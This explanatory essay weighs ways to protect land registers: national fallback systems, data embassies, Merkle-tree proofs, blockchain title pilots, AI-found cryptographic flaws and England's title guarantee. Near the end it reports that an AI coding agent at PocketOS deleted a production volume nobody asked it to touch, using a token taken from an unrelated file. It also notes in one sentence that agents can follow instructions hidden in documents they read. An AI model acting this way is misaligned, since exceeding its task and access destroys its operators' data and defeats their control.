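In Finland, the state provides the restoration platform. Välimäki (2023) describes its origins in *Finland's experiences with sector-wide backup solutions*. Several banks' core systems are outside the country, Finland depends on undersea cables for its data connections, and Finns use little cash. For years the authorities failed to persuade the industry that it needed a common fallback. Opponents said that protecting the cables would be better, or that each bank should be responsible only for its own continuity. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 ended the argument, and a law was in force by 11 July.

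The Act (Finlex, *Laki eräistä huoltovarmuuden turvaamisen järjestelyistä rahoitusalalla*, 2022) requires banks to give the Financial Stability Authority up-to-date details of deposit accounts, their owners and balances, and payment cards. The authorities chose this body largely because banks were already sending it account data for deposit insurance. Its contractors may hold the necessary card data in normal times, but they get the rest only for essential tests or once the government has activated the reserve account system. If a serious disruption stops a bank from running its essential payment services, the government decides in plenary session whether to activate the system. The Bank of Finland runs a separate reserve system for payments between banks, which it can start on its own authority.

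If a cyberattack disables a bank in Finland, a reserve system can take over its customers' accounts. Customers can then buy groceries with their debit cards, make and receive transfers in euros, and withdraw cash from some machines, but their credit cards won't work. The move may take a few days and salaries may arrive late, according to *Securing daily payments* by Finland's Ministry of Social Affairs and Health. Customers remain with their own bank, which takes the accounts back when it recovers. The ministry puts the cost of setting up the system at €6.6 million.

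The system protects Aino well if her bank's computers are down, but less well if somebody has quietly altered its ledger. The Bank of Finland's *Securing daily payments* acknowledges that the system depends on the bank's own regular reports for its balances. If a thief changes her balance and nobody notices, the bank's next report will give the authority the wrong figure. Older reports would show the difference, if the authority keeps them.

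### Estonia's copy in Luxembourg

Estonia is guarding against a more basic risk, losing the use of its own territory. It keeps copies of important registers in a data centre in Luxembourg, which it calls a data embassy. Under an agreement the two countries signed in 2017, the centre has the immunity of a physical embassy, and Estonia alone controls what is in it.

e-Estonia (2020) lists ten sets of data for the embassy:

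- the land registry and the land cadastre (the record of parcels and their boundaries)
- the population register and the register of identity documents
- the business register and the register of taxable persons
- the treasury's information system and the pension insurance register
- the court system's electronic files
- the State Gazette, which publishes the country's laws

Estonia moved the first four databases, including the land and business registries, in June 2019 and planned to move the other six by September (Euronews 2019).

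Estonia keeps a copy of its land register in Luxembourg, so an invader who seized every server in Tallinn would not have the only copy. Ordinary off-site storage abroad would give some of the same protection, but a foreign court or police force might be able to reach it. Estonia's agreement with Luxembourg grants the copy immunity, which is meant to prevent that. The protection depends on Luxembourg continuing to honour the agreement.

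The embassy's distance and immunity offer much less protection against an intruder, because at least some of its contents are not air-gapped. According to e-Estonia, some databases could be real-time copies and others periodic backups, and the centre can run critical services itself. A real-time copy in Luxembourg would let Estonian officials keep looking up owners during an invasion, but to undo a malicious deletion, Estonia would need a periodic backup made before it happened.

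## The case for tamper-evident logs, and what blockchain land-title pilots showed

Vaults and locks keep intruders away from at least one copy of a register. Supporters of tamper-evident logs think mathematics can provide much of the same protection for less money. Such a log is a list of entries linked by hashes, so anyone who holds one recent hash can detect a change to an older entry. If the building society can check in a second that the title to Aziz's house has not changed since the day of the loan, it has less reason to care how many tapes the registry keeps or who can get into the vault.

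Most registries that have tried tamper-evident logs have used a blockchain, the kind of shared ledger on which Bitcoin runs. The mathematics behind these logs is simpler than blockchains make it seem, and it works without them.

### From one hash to a chain

SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns any input, from one title to the whole register, into a 32-byte hash, usually written as 64 letters and digits. The same input always gives the same hash, but raising the price on Aziz's title from £240,000 to £240,001 would change about half of the hash's 256 bits. Nobody knows a practical way to work back from a hash to an unknown record, or to construct a different record with the same hash.

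A hash stored beside the record gives little protection, because an intruder who can change the title can also replace the hash. A hash chain makes this harder. Each new entry in the log includes the hash of the entry before it. Suppose the registry logs the removal of Joan's late husband as entry 1, the sale to Aziz as entry 2 and the mortgage as entry 3:

c1 = hash(entry 1)
c2 = hash(c1, entry 2)
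c3 = hash(c2, entry 3)

If someone alters entry 2, c2 changes, and so does c3. After four million entries, the latest hash depends on all of them. An intruder who controls the whole log can still recompute all the later hashes in seconds, so the chain helps only if somebody else has kept one of the original later hashes.

Checking a chain is also tedious. With 4.2 million updates a year, a lender checking a two-year-old mortgage against today's hash would have to go through more than eight million entries, nearly all of them about other properties.

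### A Merkle tree with eight titles

A Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, avoids this problem by combining hashes in pairs until only one, the root, remains. For example, a registry might have eight titles, of which Aziz's is number 5.

| Level | Hashes | How the registry computes them |
|---|---|---|
| Titles | h1, h2, h3, h4, h5, h6, h7, h8 | It hashes each title |
| Pairs | h12, h34, h56, h78 | It joins two neighbouring hashes and hashes the result |
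| Fours | h1234, h5678 | It does the same with the hashes of the pairs |
| Root | R | It joins h1234 and h5678 and hashes the result |

The registry computes 15 hashes in all and publishes R. To prove that Aziz's title is in the register, it gives him three of the other hashes (h6, h78 and h1234). He then does the following on his own computer.

1. He hashes his copy of the title, which gives h5.
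2. He joins h5 to h6 and hashes them, which gives h56.
3. He joins h56 to h78 and hashes them, which gives h5678.
4. He joins h1234 to h5678 and hashes them. The result should be R.

If it matches the published root, the title was in the register in exactly those words when the registry computed R. If his copy differs by one letter, step 1 gives a different hash, and so does every later step. To pass off a false title, a forger would have to find other values that still led to R, which means finding two different inputs with the same hash.

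The proof for eight titles needs three hashes because eight halves to one in three steps. In general:

hashes in a proof = log₂(number of records), rounded up

Each doubling of the register adds only one hash to the proof. The register for England and Wales, with 27 million titles, needs 25 levels of the hash tree, which cover 33.6 million titles, because 24 levels cover only 16.8 million. A proof that one title belongs to the register therefore takes 25 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 800 bytes. Printed out, that is 1,600 characters, roughly half a page. A changed title alters its own hash and the 25 above it, so 18,000 changes a day would require at most 468,000 new hashes, which a laptop can compute in about a second.

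On the day of the loan, the building society files a copy of the title and the 800-byte proof. When it finds two years later that the mortgage has vanished from the register, it can show a court the title, the proof and the root that the registry published on the day of the loan, and anyone can repeat the arithmetic. An old tape would also show the mortgage, but the court would have to trust whoever kept the tape. The proof doesn't rule out that the borrower has since repaid the loan. To settle that, the registry would also have to log every application in the same way, so that the court could see whether anybody had applied to remove the mortgage.

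### Why the root has to leave the building

If the registry keeps the root only on its own server, the intruder can delete the mortgage, recompute the tree and replace the root, and everything will match again. A dishonest registry could also show different roots to different people, giving the lender one that covers the mortgage and a buyer one that doesn't. Both tricks fail if the registry publishes the root where everyone sees the same version and the registry can't edit it later.

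The registry could print the root hash in a newspaper. It is 64 characters long and would fit in a classified advertisement, and libraries would hold copies that no intruder could reach. This would be an unusual paper fallback copy, a single printed line against which anyone could check 27 million titles. It would cost almost nothing compared with filming the register. The registry could also send the root hash each night to a few hundred lenders or to a court.

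Publishing a root does not by itself reveal a silent alteration, because the root changes every working day as people buy and sell houses. Somebody still has to look for changes that no application explains, which is impractical by hand but quick with the tree. If the registry has kept yesterday's hashes, a computer can start at the root, follow only the branches that differ, and reach the changed titles without reading the others.

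Lenders have the strongest reason to check. A lender with a million mortgages could request a fresh proof of each one every night, about 800 megabytes in total, and have its own computers look for missing entries. It would then find the deleted mortgage the next morning instead of two years later. If no lender checks, the published roots are still useful as evidence, but the alteration may go unnoticed for as long as it would have without them.

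Civil registers need an extra precaution, because the proof for one record includes its neighbour's hash, and a hash hides a record only if outsiders cannot guess the contents. Suppose Dijon used this method for its birth acts, and a stranger knew everything in Louise Martin's act except the date and minute of her birth. A year has only 525,600 minutes, so the stranger could hash every possible version of the act and see which one matched. The town hall can prevent this by adding a long random number to each act before hashing it, but it must then keep those numbers safe, because nobody can check an act without its number.

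### What a blockchain adds

A blockchain is a tamper-evident log that many computers hold jointly. Each block contains some transactions, a time and the hash of the block before it. The other computers check each new block before adding it to their own copies, so its contents are published automatically. A registry that puts its root on a large public blockchain can't take it back, because everyone else's copies would still contain it.

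Many supporters want to go further and put the titles themselves on the chain, so that buyers and sellers can transfer them with smart contracts, programs stored on a blockchain that carry out a transaction when set conditions are met. Boumezbeur, Benoughidene and colleagues (2025), in *BACP-LRS*, propose such a land register on the Ethereum blockchain, with the documents on IPFS, a system for sharing files among many computers. They argue that a central database is a single point of failure and that officials can manipulate it, while a shared ledger would keep a "golden record" that anyone could use to spot a forged document. They ran their smart contract, analysed its security and concluded that the design was feasible. This is reasonable evidence that the software works but weak evidence about land registration, since no registry had to run the system, defend it in court or explain it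 to landowners.

*Tbilisi agreement heralds significant expansion of blockchain to manage property registries*, from the American think tank New America, makes a narrower case. It says a blockchain gives a national registry a history that nobody can change and copies in many places. The unchangeable history would help a country that was trying to reduce corruption, but an actively corrupt system would reject it. The copies would suit a country that wanted its registry kept far from danger, which Estonia has arranged in Luxembourg by other means. It adds that a country's existing systems should be in decent shape before it adopts a blockchain. This is a serious limitation, because people most often recommend blockchain for the countries with the worst registers.

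### What happened in Georgia

Georgia has the longest record with blockchain land titles. It was already running a pilot in August 2016, when Sweden was still considering one, according to Red Herring's *Georgia Pilots and Sweden Ponders* (2016). Its partner was the blockchain company Bitfury. Early in 2017, Georgia announced that it would expand the trial, which aimed to register titles and record transactions on a blockchain platform (CoinDesk, 2017).

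People often link Georgia's very good reputation for honest registration to blockchain. CMI's *Anti-corruption reforms have been successful in Georgia* (2022), a post for the U4 anti-corruption centre, disputes this and gives much of the credit to longer-term institutional reforms. It cites a 2004 survey in which 97% of respondents considered the civil registry the most corrupt agency in the country. Two years later, 97% thought it free of corruption, and people no longer had to pay bribes for a passport or a land title. Blockchain arrived ten years after that, so it can't have produced the change, though it may have helped to reassure foreign investors.

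Georgia's registry agency has since built its own platform for selling property by smart contract. *Groundbreaking Smart Contracts in Land Registration* (Jashiashvili and Grigolia, 2026) describes the first sale, on 6 November 2024, which involved a Georgian citizen living in Sweden. AI software helps to check the parties' identities, so nobody has to come to an office. Jashiashvili and Grigolia both work for the agency, so their account is not independent, and a first sale is little evidence of how the system copes with a disputed one. Georgian law determines whether the platform changes which record prevails in court. The agency describes the platform as a way to carry out transactions, which suggests that the official register still prevails.

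### Sweden, Honduras and the smaller trials

Sweden should have been an easier place to succeed, because it had a trusted government and a register in good order. Its land registry, Lantmäteriet, worked with the company ChromaWay, and by 2017 banks were joining the next phase of the trial. CoinDesk reported that one of them had already said it had no plans to implement the platform and was taking part only to learn about the technology. A shared ledger is of little use if lenders won't adopt it, and there is no sign that Swedish titles moved onto one. Perhaps the trial worked well enough technically, but the banks didn't have the problem it solved.

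Honduras had a more obvious need, because it had suffered fraud in land titling. The government planned a blockchain register with Factom, an American start-up, and intended the pilot to cover all of the country's titles. When Georgia widened its trial in 2017, New America already counted Honduras among the countries that had declared an interest. Boumezbeur and colleagues still described the scheme in the future tense in 2025, which is a bad sign for a pilot of its age and fits New America's warning about countries whose registers are in poor shape.

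Boumezbeur and colleagues mention two smaller trials, a pilot in Brazil in which a company put property registrations on a blockchain, and a test of property transfers in South Burlington, Vermont, with the company Propy. Both show that software can record a sale on a blockchain, but like the trials in Sweden and Honduras, neither made the blockchain the authoritative local record.

### Bergen County's 370,000 deeds

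In late May 2025, Bergen County, New Jersey, which has nearly a million residents, announced a five-year contract with Balcony, a company that manages land records, to put 370,000 property deeds on the Avalanche blockchain. The deeds cover property worth about $240 billion. Inman's *Historic $240B Blockchain Deed Project Launches In New Jersey* (2025) reports Avalanche's claim that this was the largest American project of its kind to date.

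Deeds.com's *Setting the Example* reports that Balcony charges the Bergen County clerk $100,000 a year, which over five years comes to about $1.35 a deed. Ledger Insights' *Bergen County partners with Balcony for $240 billion property tokenization project* reports that the system should cut the time to process a deed by more than 90% and give the county a searchable chain of title across all 70 of its municipalities. These projections date from the launch, before anyone could have measured the results. Much of the saving would come from digitising and indexing the deeds, which a county can do with an ordinary database.

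Balcony's chief executive, Dan Silverman, told reporters that deeds sat in databases "vulnerable to tampering, ransomware and fraud", according to Banking Dive. A blockchain deals well with tampering, but it helps against ransomware only if complete, readable deeds, not just their hashes, survive outside the county's own systems. It does very little against a forged deed, because the clerk would record the forgery in the usual way and the blockchain would then preserve it.

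The contract runs until 2030, but even if it succeeds completely, the blockchain would not determine who owns a house. New Jersey is a deeds recording state, where a recorder certifies only that somebody filed a particular document on a particular day. A tamper-evident log can prove that, so it may suit New Jersey better than England, where the register is meant to settle who the owner is and hashing cannot establish ownership.

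### Lost keys, court orders and missing data

A tamper-evident log proves that an entry has not changed since it was made, but not that the entry was true in the first place. Supporters can fairly reply that no second copy would do better, and that a log at least shows when a false entry was made and which application it came from.

The difficulty with keys is more specific to blockchains. On a public blockchain, whoever holds a secret key controls the assets attached to it, and nobody can reset a lost one. This doesn't suit land, because some authority has to be able to transfer a title without the owner's key. Joan and her husband owned their house jointly. If the sale had needed both their keys and he had died without telling her where his was, she could never have sold it. Titles also have to change hands against owners' will when lenders repossess houses, courts divide them in a divorce,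 or governments buy them compulsorily for roads.

Court orders raise the same problem in reverse. Suppose a judge rules a transfer fraudulent and orders the registry to put Joan's name back. Boumezbeur and colleagues, citing Ethereum's documentation, note that smart contract transactions are irreversible by default. Unless the programmers provided for court orders, the blockchain will still list the fraudster as the owner when Joan legally owns the land, and buyers will have to learn to ignore it.

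Supporters have a good answer to part of this. The current record can change even if its history can't. The registry can leave the fraudulent transfer in place and add a new entry that reverses it, citing the court order, just as accountants correct a ledger without rubbing out the old entry. It can also require both a registrar and a court officer to use their keys for any override, and keep a visible record of every override. This is a real improvement on an administrator's password that can delete a mortgage without trace.

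But once a registry and a court can override any owner, people have to trust them, which leaves little for thousands of independent computers to decide. A blockchain is still a convenient place to publish a root, though a registry that needs only that can print the root in a newspaper and avoid issuing secret keys to every homeowner.

Hashes cannot restore lost data. Supporters' best reply is that they never meant hashes to replace backups, and that hashes make every surviving copy more useful. At present, a registry rebuilding from scattered copies would have to decide which ones to trust. If HM Land Registry had issued each of its 19.5 million official copies in 2025-26 with a proof, Aziz could bring in his, and a clerk could confirm in seconds that it matched the register on the copy's date. It wouldn't matter who had kept it. Even a copy of the database bought back from the intruder who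 stole it would be safe to use once it had been checked against the last good root. Supporters are right that keeping copies isolated matters much less under this arrangement, but somebody must still have a copy, and there may be none outside the registry for a house that nobody has sold or mortgaged in thirty years.

Boumezbeur and colleagues propose storing the documents on IPFS, which would fill that gap for as long as at least one computer on the network kept them. A registry relying on this would need to pay for the storage and test it, as it would with tapes.

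### Whether AI has weakened the mathematics

All of this assumes that the cryptography is sound, and by late 2026 AI systems were finding cryptographic flaws that experts had missed. The risk to a register depends on whether a flaw affects its hashes or its digital signatures. A hash involves no secret, and anyone can compute it. A registrar signs an entry with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature came from that registrar. Logs usually use both, with hashes to show that old entries have not changed and signatures to show who made them. Someone who broke the signatures could add a false entry in the registrar's name, but that would not help them alter an old entry covered by a published root.

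In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) announced an attack on HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The American standards body NIST was evaluating HAWK, and nobody yet relied on it. *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* (Birch, 2026) reports that experts had studied the scheme for two years before the AI model Claude Mythos Preview found a hidden symmetry in about 60 hours. Against the smallest test version, an attacker could now work out a secret key in roughly 2^38 steps instead of 2^64, which is 67 million times fewer. HAWK's designers confirmed the flaw and withdrew the scheme.

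A second result concerned ML-DSA, one of NIST's new signature standards, which institutions are starting to adopt. In November Anthropic gave outside cryptographers a new quantum attack on the mathematical problems behind it. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers who review such incidents, estimated that the attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations to break the smallest version of ML-DSA. That is many more than the known attacks need, and even those are out of reach. The group expected improvements and recommended that institutions keep adopting the new standards, in systems that let them replace a scheme quickly if it fails.

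Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced on 5 December that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms. They said that NIST's post-quantum standards were unaffected and that the public faced no immediate threat, but they are hurrying to move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027.

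The best clue to what the companies found is an advisory that the US National Security Agency (NSA) issued on 2 December. Valsorda (2026), a cryptography engineer, reads it in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* as meaning that 256-bit elliptic curves are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". Elliptic curves are mathematical objects on which many signature schemes depend, including two of the most widely used, ECDSA with the P-256 curve and Ed25519, which would be affected. Valsorda notes that the agency told organisations to look for these two schemes in their systems but still accepts the larger P-384 curve and an older method, RSA, for now.

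Garrett (2026) is more careful in *What do we do with keys?*, because the NSA typically recommends only one algorithm from each broad family, so a scheme missing from its list isn't necessarily weak. Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist at Columbia University, agrees with Valsorda that some curves are no longer strong enough. In SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026), he takes the continued acceptance of RSA as a hint that AI has made no progress on factoring large numbers. But according to Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, was briefed on the discovery and told people to assume that it affected RSA as well. Valsorda is probably right about the 256-bit curves, but it is less clear whether RSA is affected.

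This matters a lot for blockchain land titles, because Ethereum and Avalanche accounts sign their transactions with a 256-bit elliptic curve. Valsorda does not name that curve, but it is not one of the two that the NSA still accepts. If the weakness extends to it, someone with enough computing power could work out an owner's secret key and sign away the house, and the blockchain would accept the transfer as genuine. A county clerk who kept the power to refuse or reverse entries could correct the record.

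Hashes have held up much better, with no public sign by early December that AI had weakened SHA-256 or any other standard hash function. Aumasson (2026), in *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*, argued in July that they would hold, and his reason still stands after the December news. Signature schemes rest on mathematical structures that an attacker can reason about, whereas the designer of a hash function tries to remove all structure by repeating a messy sequence of simple operations until nothing simpler describes the result. Aumasson helped design one of these functions, BLAKE3, so he has a stake in the argument. He was also confident that language models would not break any established scheme, which now looks too strong if he meant signatures as well. He makes an exception for "algebraic" hash functions such as Poseidon, which have a mathematical structure and which some blockchain systems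 use because they suit certain kinds of proof. A registry doesn't need them and should choose SHA-256 or a similarly conventional function.

Brute force would not work either. To replace Aziz's title with a false one under the same SHA-256 hash, a forger would need about 2^256 attempts with an ordinary computer, or about 2^128 with a quantum computer. At a trillion attempts a second, the quantum search would take some 800 million times the age of the universe, according to an executive at the security company Tenable cited in the Chinese news report *AI破解加密传言反转，但OpenAI模型仅用五小时完成高难度网攻测试* (南, 2026). A corrupt official who could write both versions in advance would need only about 2^128 attempts on an ordinary computer, because any two matching records would do, but that is still far out of reach.

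The more likely failure is in how a registry uses the hash. Naskrecki (2026), in *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, set AI agents to attack published cryptographic designs and broke eight of them, including a signature scheme's own hash construction, for which the agents found two readable messages with the same hash. These were research designs, and each flaw lay in how the designers had combined the parts. One recurring mistake was to join pieces of data of varying length without marking where each one ends. A registry could easily make the same mistake. If its software joins the flat number and the house number before hashing, flat 1 at number 23 and flat 12 at number 3 both become "123". They then give the same hash, even though SHA-256 is working correctly, and a proof for one would pass as a proof for the other.

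Registries can also use the difference between hashes and signatures to protect their existing entries now. Suppose a registry has signed every entry since 2020 with P-256, and in 2028 a forger learns to copy its signature. The forger could then produce a mortgage dated 2024 with a perfect signature. But if the registry had hashed all its signed entries into one tree and printed the root in a newspaper in December 2026, only the genuine mortgages from 2024 would have a proof leading to that root.

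## The case for one guaranteed digital register

Supporters of a single register argue that buyers need one reliable answer about who can sell a property. When Imran Aziz's solicitor looks up the Leeds house, one search settles the question, and the state guarantees the answer. If a paper register also had legal force, the solicitor would have to check both and hold up the sale whenever they differed. Supporters think the state should instead focus on one digital record, protect it with ordinary backups and strict access controls, and compensate the few people it fails.

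England and Wales have one guaranteed digital land register. HM Land Registry says the land and property in its 27 million titles is worth nearly £9 trillion.

### How registration replaces the deeds

The register covers more than 90% of the land area of England and Wales. Ownership of the rest still depends on old deeds, which can be lost or forged. Once the owner registers the land, the register is conclusive proof of ownership under *Land Registration Act 2002, Section 58* (2002), and buyers no longer need the deeds.

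Section 1, as it appears in the Ministry of Justice's *Amended Land Registration Act 2002* (2025), leaves the form of the register to rules, so the law does not require it to be digital. The legal argument depends on there being only one register.

Such a strict rule needs a way to correct mistakes, which section 65 and Schedule 4 of the *Land Registration Act 2002* provide. A court or the registrar can correct the register, but an innocent owner in possession usually keeps the land unless their own carelessness contributed to the mistake or it would be unjust not to make the correction.

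### Who gets the house and who gets the money

Suppose the woman with the forged passport sold Joan's house in 2026 to Daniel Reeve, who paid £240,000 in good faith and moved in. Joan, who was living abroad, finds out in 2034, when the house is worth £320,000. Only one of them can have the house, and the other can claim an indemnity, the payment provided by the title guarantee, under *Land Registration Act 2002, Schedule 8*.

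If Joan gets the house back, Schedule 8 lets Reeve, as an innocent owner, claim an indemnity as if the forged transfer had been genuine. Otherwise the registry could argue that he lost nothing when it removed his name, because a forged transfer normally conveys nothing. Schedule 8 caps his indemnity for the house at its value just before the correction, £320,000.

If Reeve keeps the house, Joan's compensation is capped at £240,000, the house's value when the registry made the mistake. That could leave her £80,000 short of the price of a similar house, although the schedule allows for rules that add interest.

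Lenders had to go to court to establish how far this protection reached. In *Swift 1st Ltd v The Chief Land Registrar* (Patten, 2015), the Court of Appeal ruled that a lender whose registered mortgage turned out to be a forgery could claim an indemnity, even though the rightful owner had been occupying the property throughout. Walker Morris, a law firm that welcomed the ruling, wrote that indemnities had previously been so hard to obtain that the state guarantee was "a somewhat empty promise".

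However, the guarantee pays nothing to a claimant whose own fraud played any part in the loss, or whose carelessness was the whole cause. If a building society's poor identity checks were partly to blame for its loss, the registry pays it less. The registry can then try to recover the money from the fraudster, but in 2025-26 it recovered only £112,192 from all its claims against others.

### What the guarantee costs

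In 2025-26 HM Land Registry processed 4.6 million changes to the register and charged £1.6 million to its accounts for 948 indemnity claims. That charge was about a third of one per cent of its operating costs. The year before, it charged £6.0 million for about 750 claims.

The fall is misleading because one large claim explains it. The registry set aside £4.0 million for that claim in 2024-25 and then reduced the sum to £2.2 million, which took £1.8 million off the following year's charge. Without that claim, the charge would have risen. The registry's actual payouts did rise, including those for fraud, which HM Land Registry's *The true picture of property fraud in England and Wales* (2025) put at £398,964 for 2024-25.

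| | 2024-25 | 2025-26 |
|---|---|---|
| Indemnity charge | £6.0 million | £1.6 million |
| Charge without the one large claim | About £2.0 million | About £3.4 million |
| Money paid out | £1.62 million on 745 claims | £2.44 million on 775 claims |
| Part of that for fraud and forgery | £0.40 million on 4 claims | £0.93 million on 5 claims |
| Total operating costs | £437.9 million | £473.8 million |

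The payments in 2025-26 come to only about 9p for each title in the register. Errors in filed extracts, lost documents and other administrative mistakes made up 593 of the 775 claims but 8% of the money. The five fraud claims accounted for 38% of the money, and the largest payment, £580,183, was for a forged transfer.

The cost is low, but not every claimant got what they asked for. The registry settled the paid claims for £2.4 million, against a recorded maximum of £5.8 million. It settled another 278 claims for nothing, including two fraud claims that it had valued at £985,000. Some of these claims were presumably inflated or unfounded, but the published totals don't show how many.

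More payments may follow. The registry received 1,072 new claims during the year, worth £12.8 million, and nine fraud claims accounted for nearly half of that amount. Claims can take years to arrive, so the payments in any one year are a poor measure of how much fraud took place that year.

### How Americans insure their titles

In most American states, private title insurance takes the place of a state guarantee. Before a sale closes, a title company searches the records, lists the problems it finds, and then sells a policy for a single premium, usually excluding any unresolved problems. If an old claim or a forged deed surfaces later, the insurer pays for the legal defence. If the buyer loses the house, it pays compensation up to the policy limit, normally the purchase price. A lender's policy protects only the lender, so a buyer who wants cover needs a separate one.

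A standard American policy covers only defects that existed on the day it began. If a forger "sells" the house three years later, the owner may have no cover, although some more expensive policies include it. The English guarantee is broader in this respect because it continues for as long as the title is on the register, and owners don't have to remember to buy it.

American title companies can't safely insure a title without searching it, so many keep private archives that could help a county rebuild lost files. England has no comparable private record, because its guarantee removed most of the reason to keep one. A supporter of the single register would call the American archives wasteful, since companies pay to maintain and search records that a guaranteed register would make unnecessary.

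### The controls offered in place of a second record

HM Land Registry's free Property Alert service emails owners when somebody applies to change a title they are watching. In one case, an alert came for a bungalow being sold for £360,000, well below the local average. The owners visited and found new locks and a For Sale sign. They contacted the registry, which cancelled the application. A paper copy would have shown that they owned the bungalow, but it would not have alerted them in time to stop the application.

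The service had more than 900,000 active accounts by the end of 2025-26, 14.6% more than a year earlier. According to LandlordZONE, a news site for landlords, one account can watch up to ten properties, so they could cover at most about nine million titles, a third of the register. If most people watch only their own home, the accounts cover closer to 3% of it. Owners can also ask for a counter-fraud restriction, an entry that requires extra checks before anyone can sell, lease or mortgage the property.

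Since August 2025 the registry has also been ready to accept deeds with qualified electronic signatures. The signing service checks the signer's identity with a biometric test, such as facial recognition, then creates a record that nobody can alter without detection. A deed signed this way needs no witness. Nationwide Building Society was the first lender to submit such a mortgage, and the registry is still helping early users adopt the system. The woman with the forged passport would have to pass the biometric test as well as produce a convincing document. But the method depends on digital signatures, so the registry and its suppliers need to be able to replace any scheme that the recent AI discoveries have weakened.

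The third control is human judgement. Under HM Land Registry's strategy, its experts will concentrate on complex cases. Investigators can also see connections that a single application doesn't reveal. After a report to the registry's fraud line about several addresses, its counter-fraud team linked a group of people and companies, some using aliases, to 29 applications in London and the South East, and the registry cancelled the fraudulent ones. In April 2025 the main offender received a ten-year sentence for 76 fraud and identity offences, some involving property. As the registry automates ordinary sales, it will have to keep looking for such patterns without relying on a caseworker to notice them.

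The number of frauds these controls stop is less clear. The annual report for 2025-26 lists "63 fraudulent registrations prevented" on one page, but elsewhere it values the fraudulent applications prevented at more than £63 million, and in a third passage at about £60 million. The 63 is probably a count, because the corresponding entry in the previous year's *Performance report* was "669 fraudulent registrations prevented since 2009", which is clearly a number of cases. Ahmed (2026), in *Property hijacking prompts need for better homeowner ID verification*, also reports a Freedom of Information reply that gives a similar number, 55 cases of property hijacking for 2025-26. Both 63 cases and £63 million could be right, but the average would then be about £1 million per fraud, compared with roughly £690,000 the year before, so somebody may have copied one figure into the wrong place.

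Known fraud is rare. In 2024-25 the registry identified 86 fraudulent applications among 4.4 million, about one in 51,500, though this excludes any fraud that went unnoticed. Peter Gatenby of the consultancy Novus Strategy told Ahmed that AI can produce increasingly convincing fake documents, so today's figures may understate future risk. He also pointed out that each organisation in a sale checks identity separately and none sees the whole transaction. Gatenby is promoting his own remedy, a single high-quality check that other organisations can reuse, but his criticism is fair.

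Alerts, signatures and human reviewers all depend on an application, so they miss silent alterations made without one, such as the deletion of the mortgage on the Leeds house. Only access controls, monitoring and backups protect against those.

### If an attack altered thousands of titles

The guarantee's low cost is good evidence about the risk of isolated frauds and mistakes, but much weaker evidence about the risk of an attack on the whole register, because no recorded claim involved anything like one.

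The registry's provision for future payments has the same weakness. It stood at £43.3 million in March 2026, including £33.7 million for claims that nobody had yet made. Actuaries estimate it from past claims, and the registry acknowledges that it doesn't know how many unreported errors the register contains. Under the most pessimistic scenarios in the accounts, which combine changes such as 10% more unreported claims and slightly higher inflation, the two parts of the provision total about £63 million. The registry notes that even this is not its maximum liability.

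Dividing £9 trillion by 27 million titles gives an average of about £333,000, so the whole provision would cover the complete loss of 130 average titles. If an attack permanently corrupted one title in a thousand, and every affected owner lost the full value of their property, the bill would be about £9 billion, more than 200 times the provision and about 18 times the registry's annual income. The Treasury could still pay, because the provision is an accounting estimate and does not cap what the state owes. But since April 2026 the registry has had to cover its running costs from its own income, and its fees could not meet a bill of that size.

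Working out what the registry owed would be harder than finding the money. Schedule 8 does not allow payment for an uncorrected mistake until somebody has decided whether to correct the register, which means working out what it should have said. If the mistake stays, the cap on payment depends on the property's value on the day the mistake occurred, so somebody also has to date the change. The application file shows both the correct entry and the date when there is one forged transfer. If an intruder altered 27,000 titles without any applications, the registry would need a reliable earlier copy before it could calculate what it owed.

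Supporters of the single register reply that ordinary backups provide that copy. A backup has no legal force and nobody consults it in normal times, so it never competes with the register. After an attack, staff could compare the two, find the altered titles and correct them, and the state would have to compensate only the people whom a correction couldn't help. This is a good answer because it gives the registry the evidence it needs without creating a second authoritative record.

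The answer depends on the backups surviving the same attack and going back far enough, and a copy that met both conditions would be much like the offline copies that others are asking for. At the end of 2025-26, the registry judged that its cyber risk had increased during the year and was above the low level it was willing to accept. It recorded 49 cyber incidents, none of which caused significant or lasting disruption, and it has been rehearsing its response and recovery.

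Even a perfect backup can't undo everything if people have already relied on the false entries. Suppose Aziz sells the Leeds house after the building society's mortgage has vanished from the register. The new buyer sees a clean title and pays the full price. A backup proves the mortgage existed, but restoring the mortgage would leave an innocent buyer with Aziz's debt on the house, and if it were left off, the building society would lose its security. One of them will need compensation, and the number of such cases would grow with every week the attack went unnoticed.

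## What AI agents change about the risk

The guarantee on English titles costs little because few frauds succeed and no recorded claim has come from an attack on the whole register. That history mostly covers years when people typed the entries and carried out the attacks. The case for an extra copy depends partly on whether AI has since made corruption of the register more likely, faster or harder to detect.

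AI can damage a register in three ways. An agent that the institution itself uses can make a mistake, or follow an instruction hidden in a document it reads. An outside attacker can use AI to break in. A fraudster can use AI to forge papers, a voice or a face and get a false entry accepted through the proper procedure. Different controls protect against each of these, and a copy that helps with one can be useless against another.

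### Nine seconds at PocketOS

The fullest account of the first route comes from car hire. PocketOS sells software that rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and customers. On Friday 24 April 2026 an AI coding agent was doing a routine job in the company's staging environment, a test copy of the system where mistakes should do no harm. The agent was Cursor, a widely used coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, described what it did:

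1. It met a credential mismatch, meaning that a login it needed did not work.
2. It set out to fix this by deleting a volume, a virtual disk, at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
3. It needed an access token, a long password that one program presents to another, and found one in a file unrelated to the job. Crane had created that token for adding and removing web addresses.
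4. It sent Railway a single command. Railway's system accepted the token and deleted the volume without asking for confirmation.

The volume, which held the live database, was gone in nine seconds. Railway kept the volume's backups on the same volume, so Crane lost those too, and the newest remaining copy was three months old.

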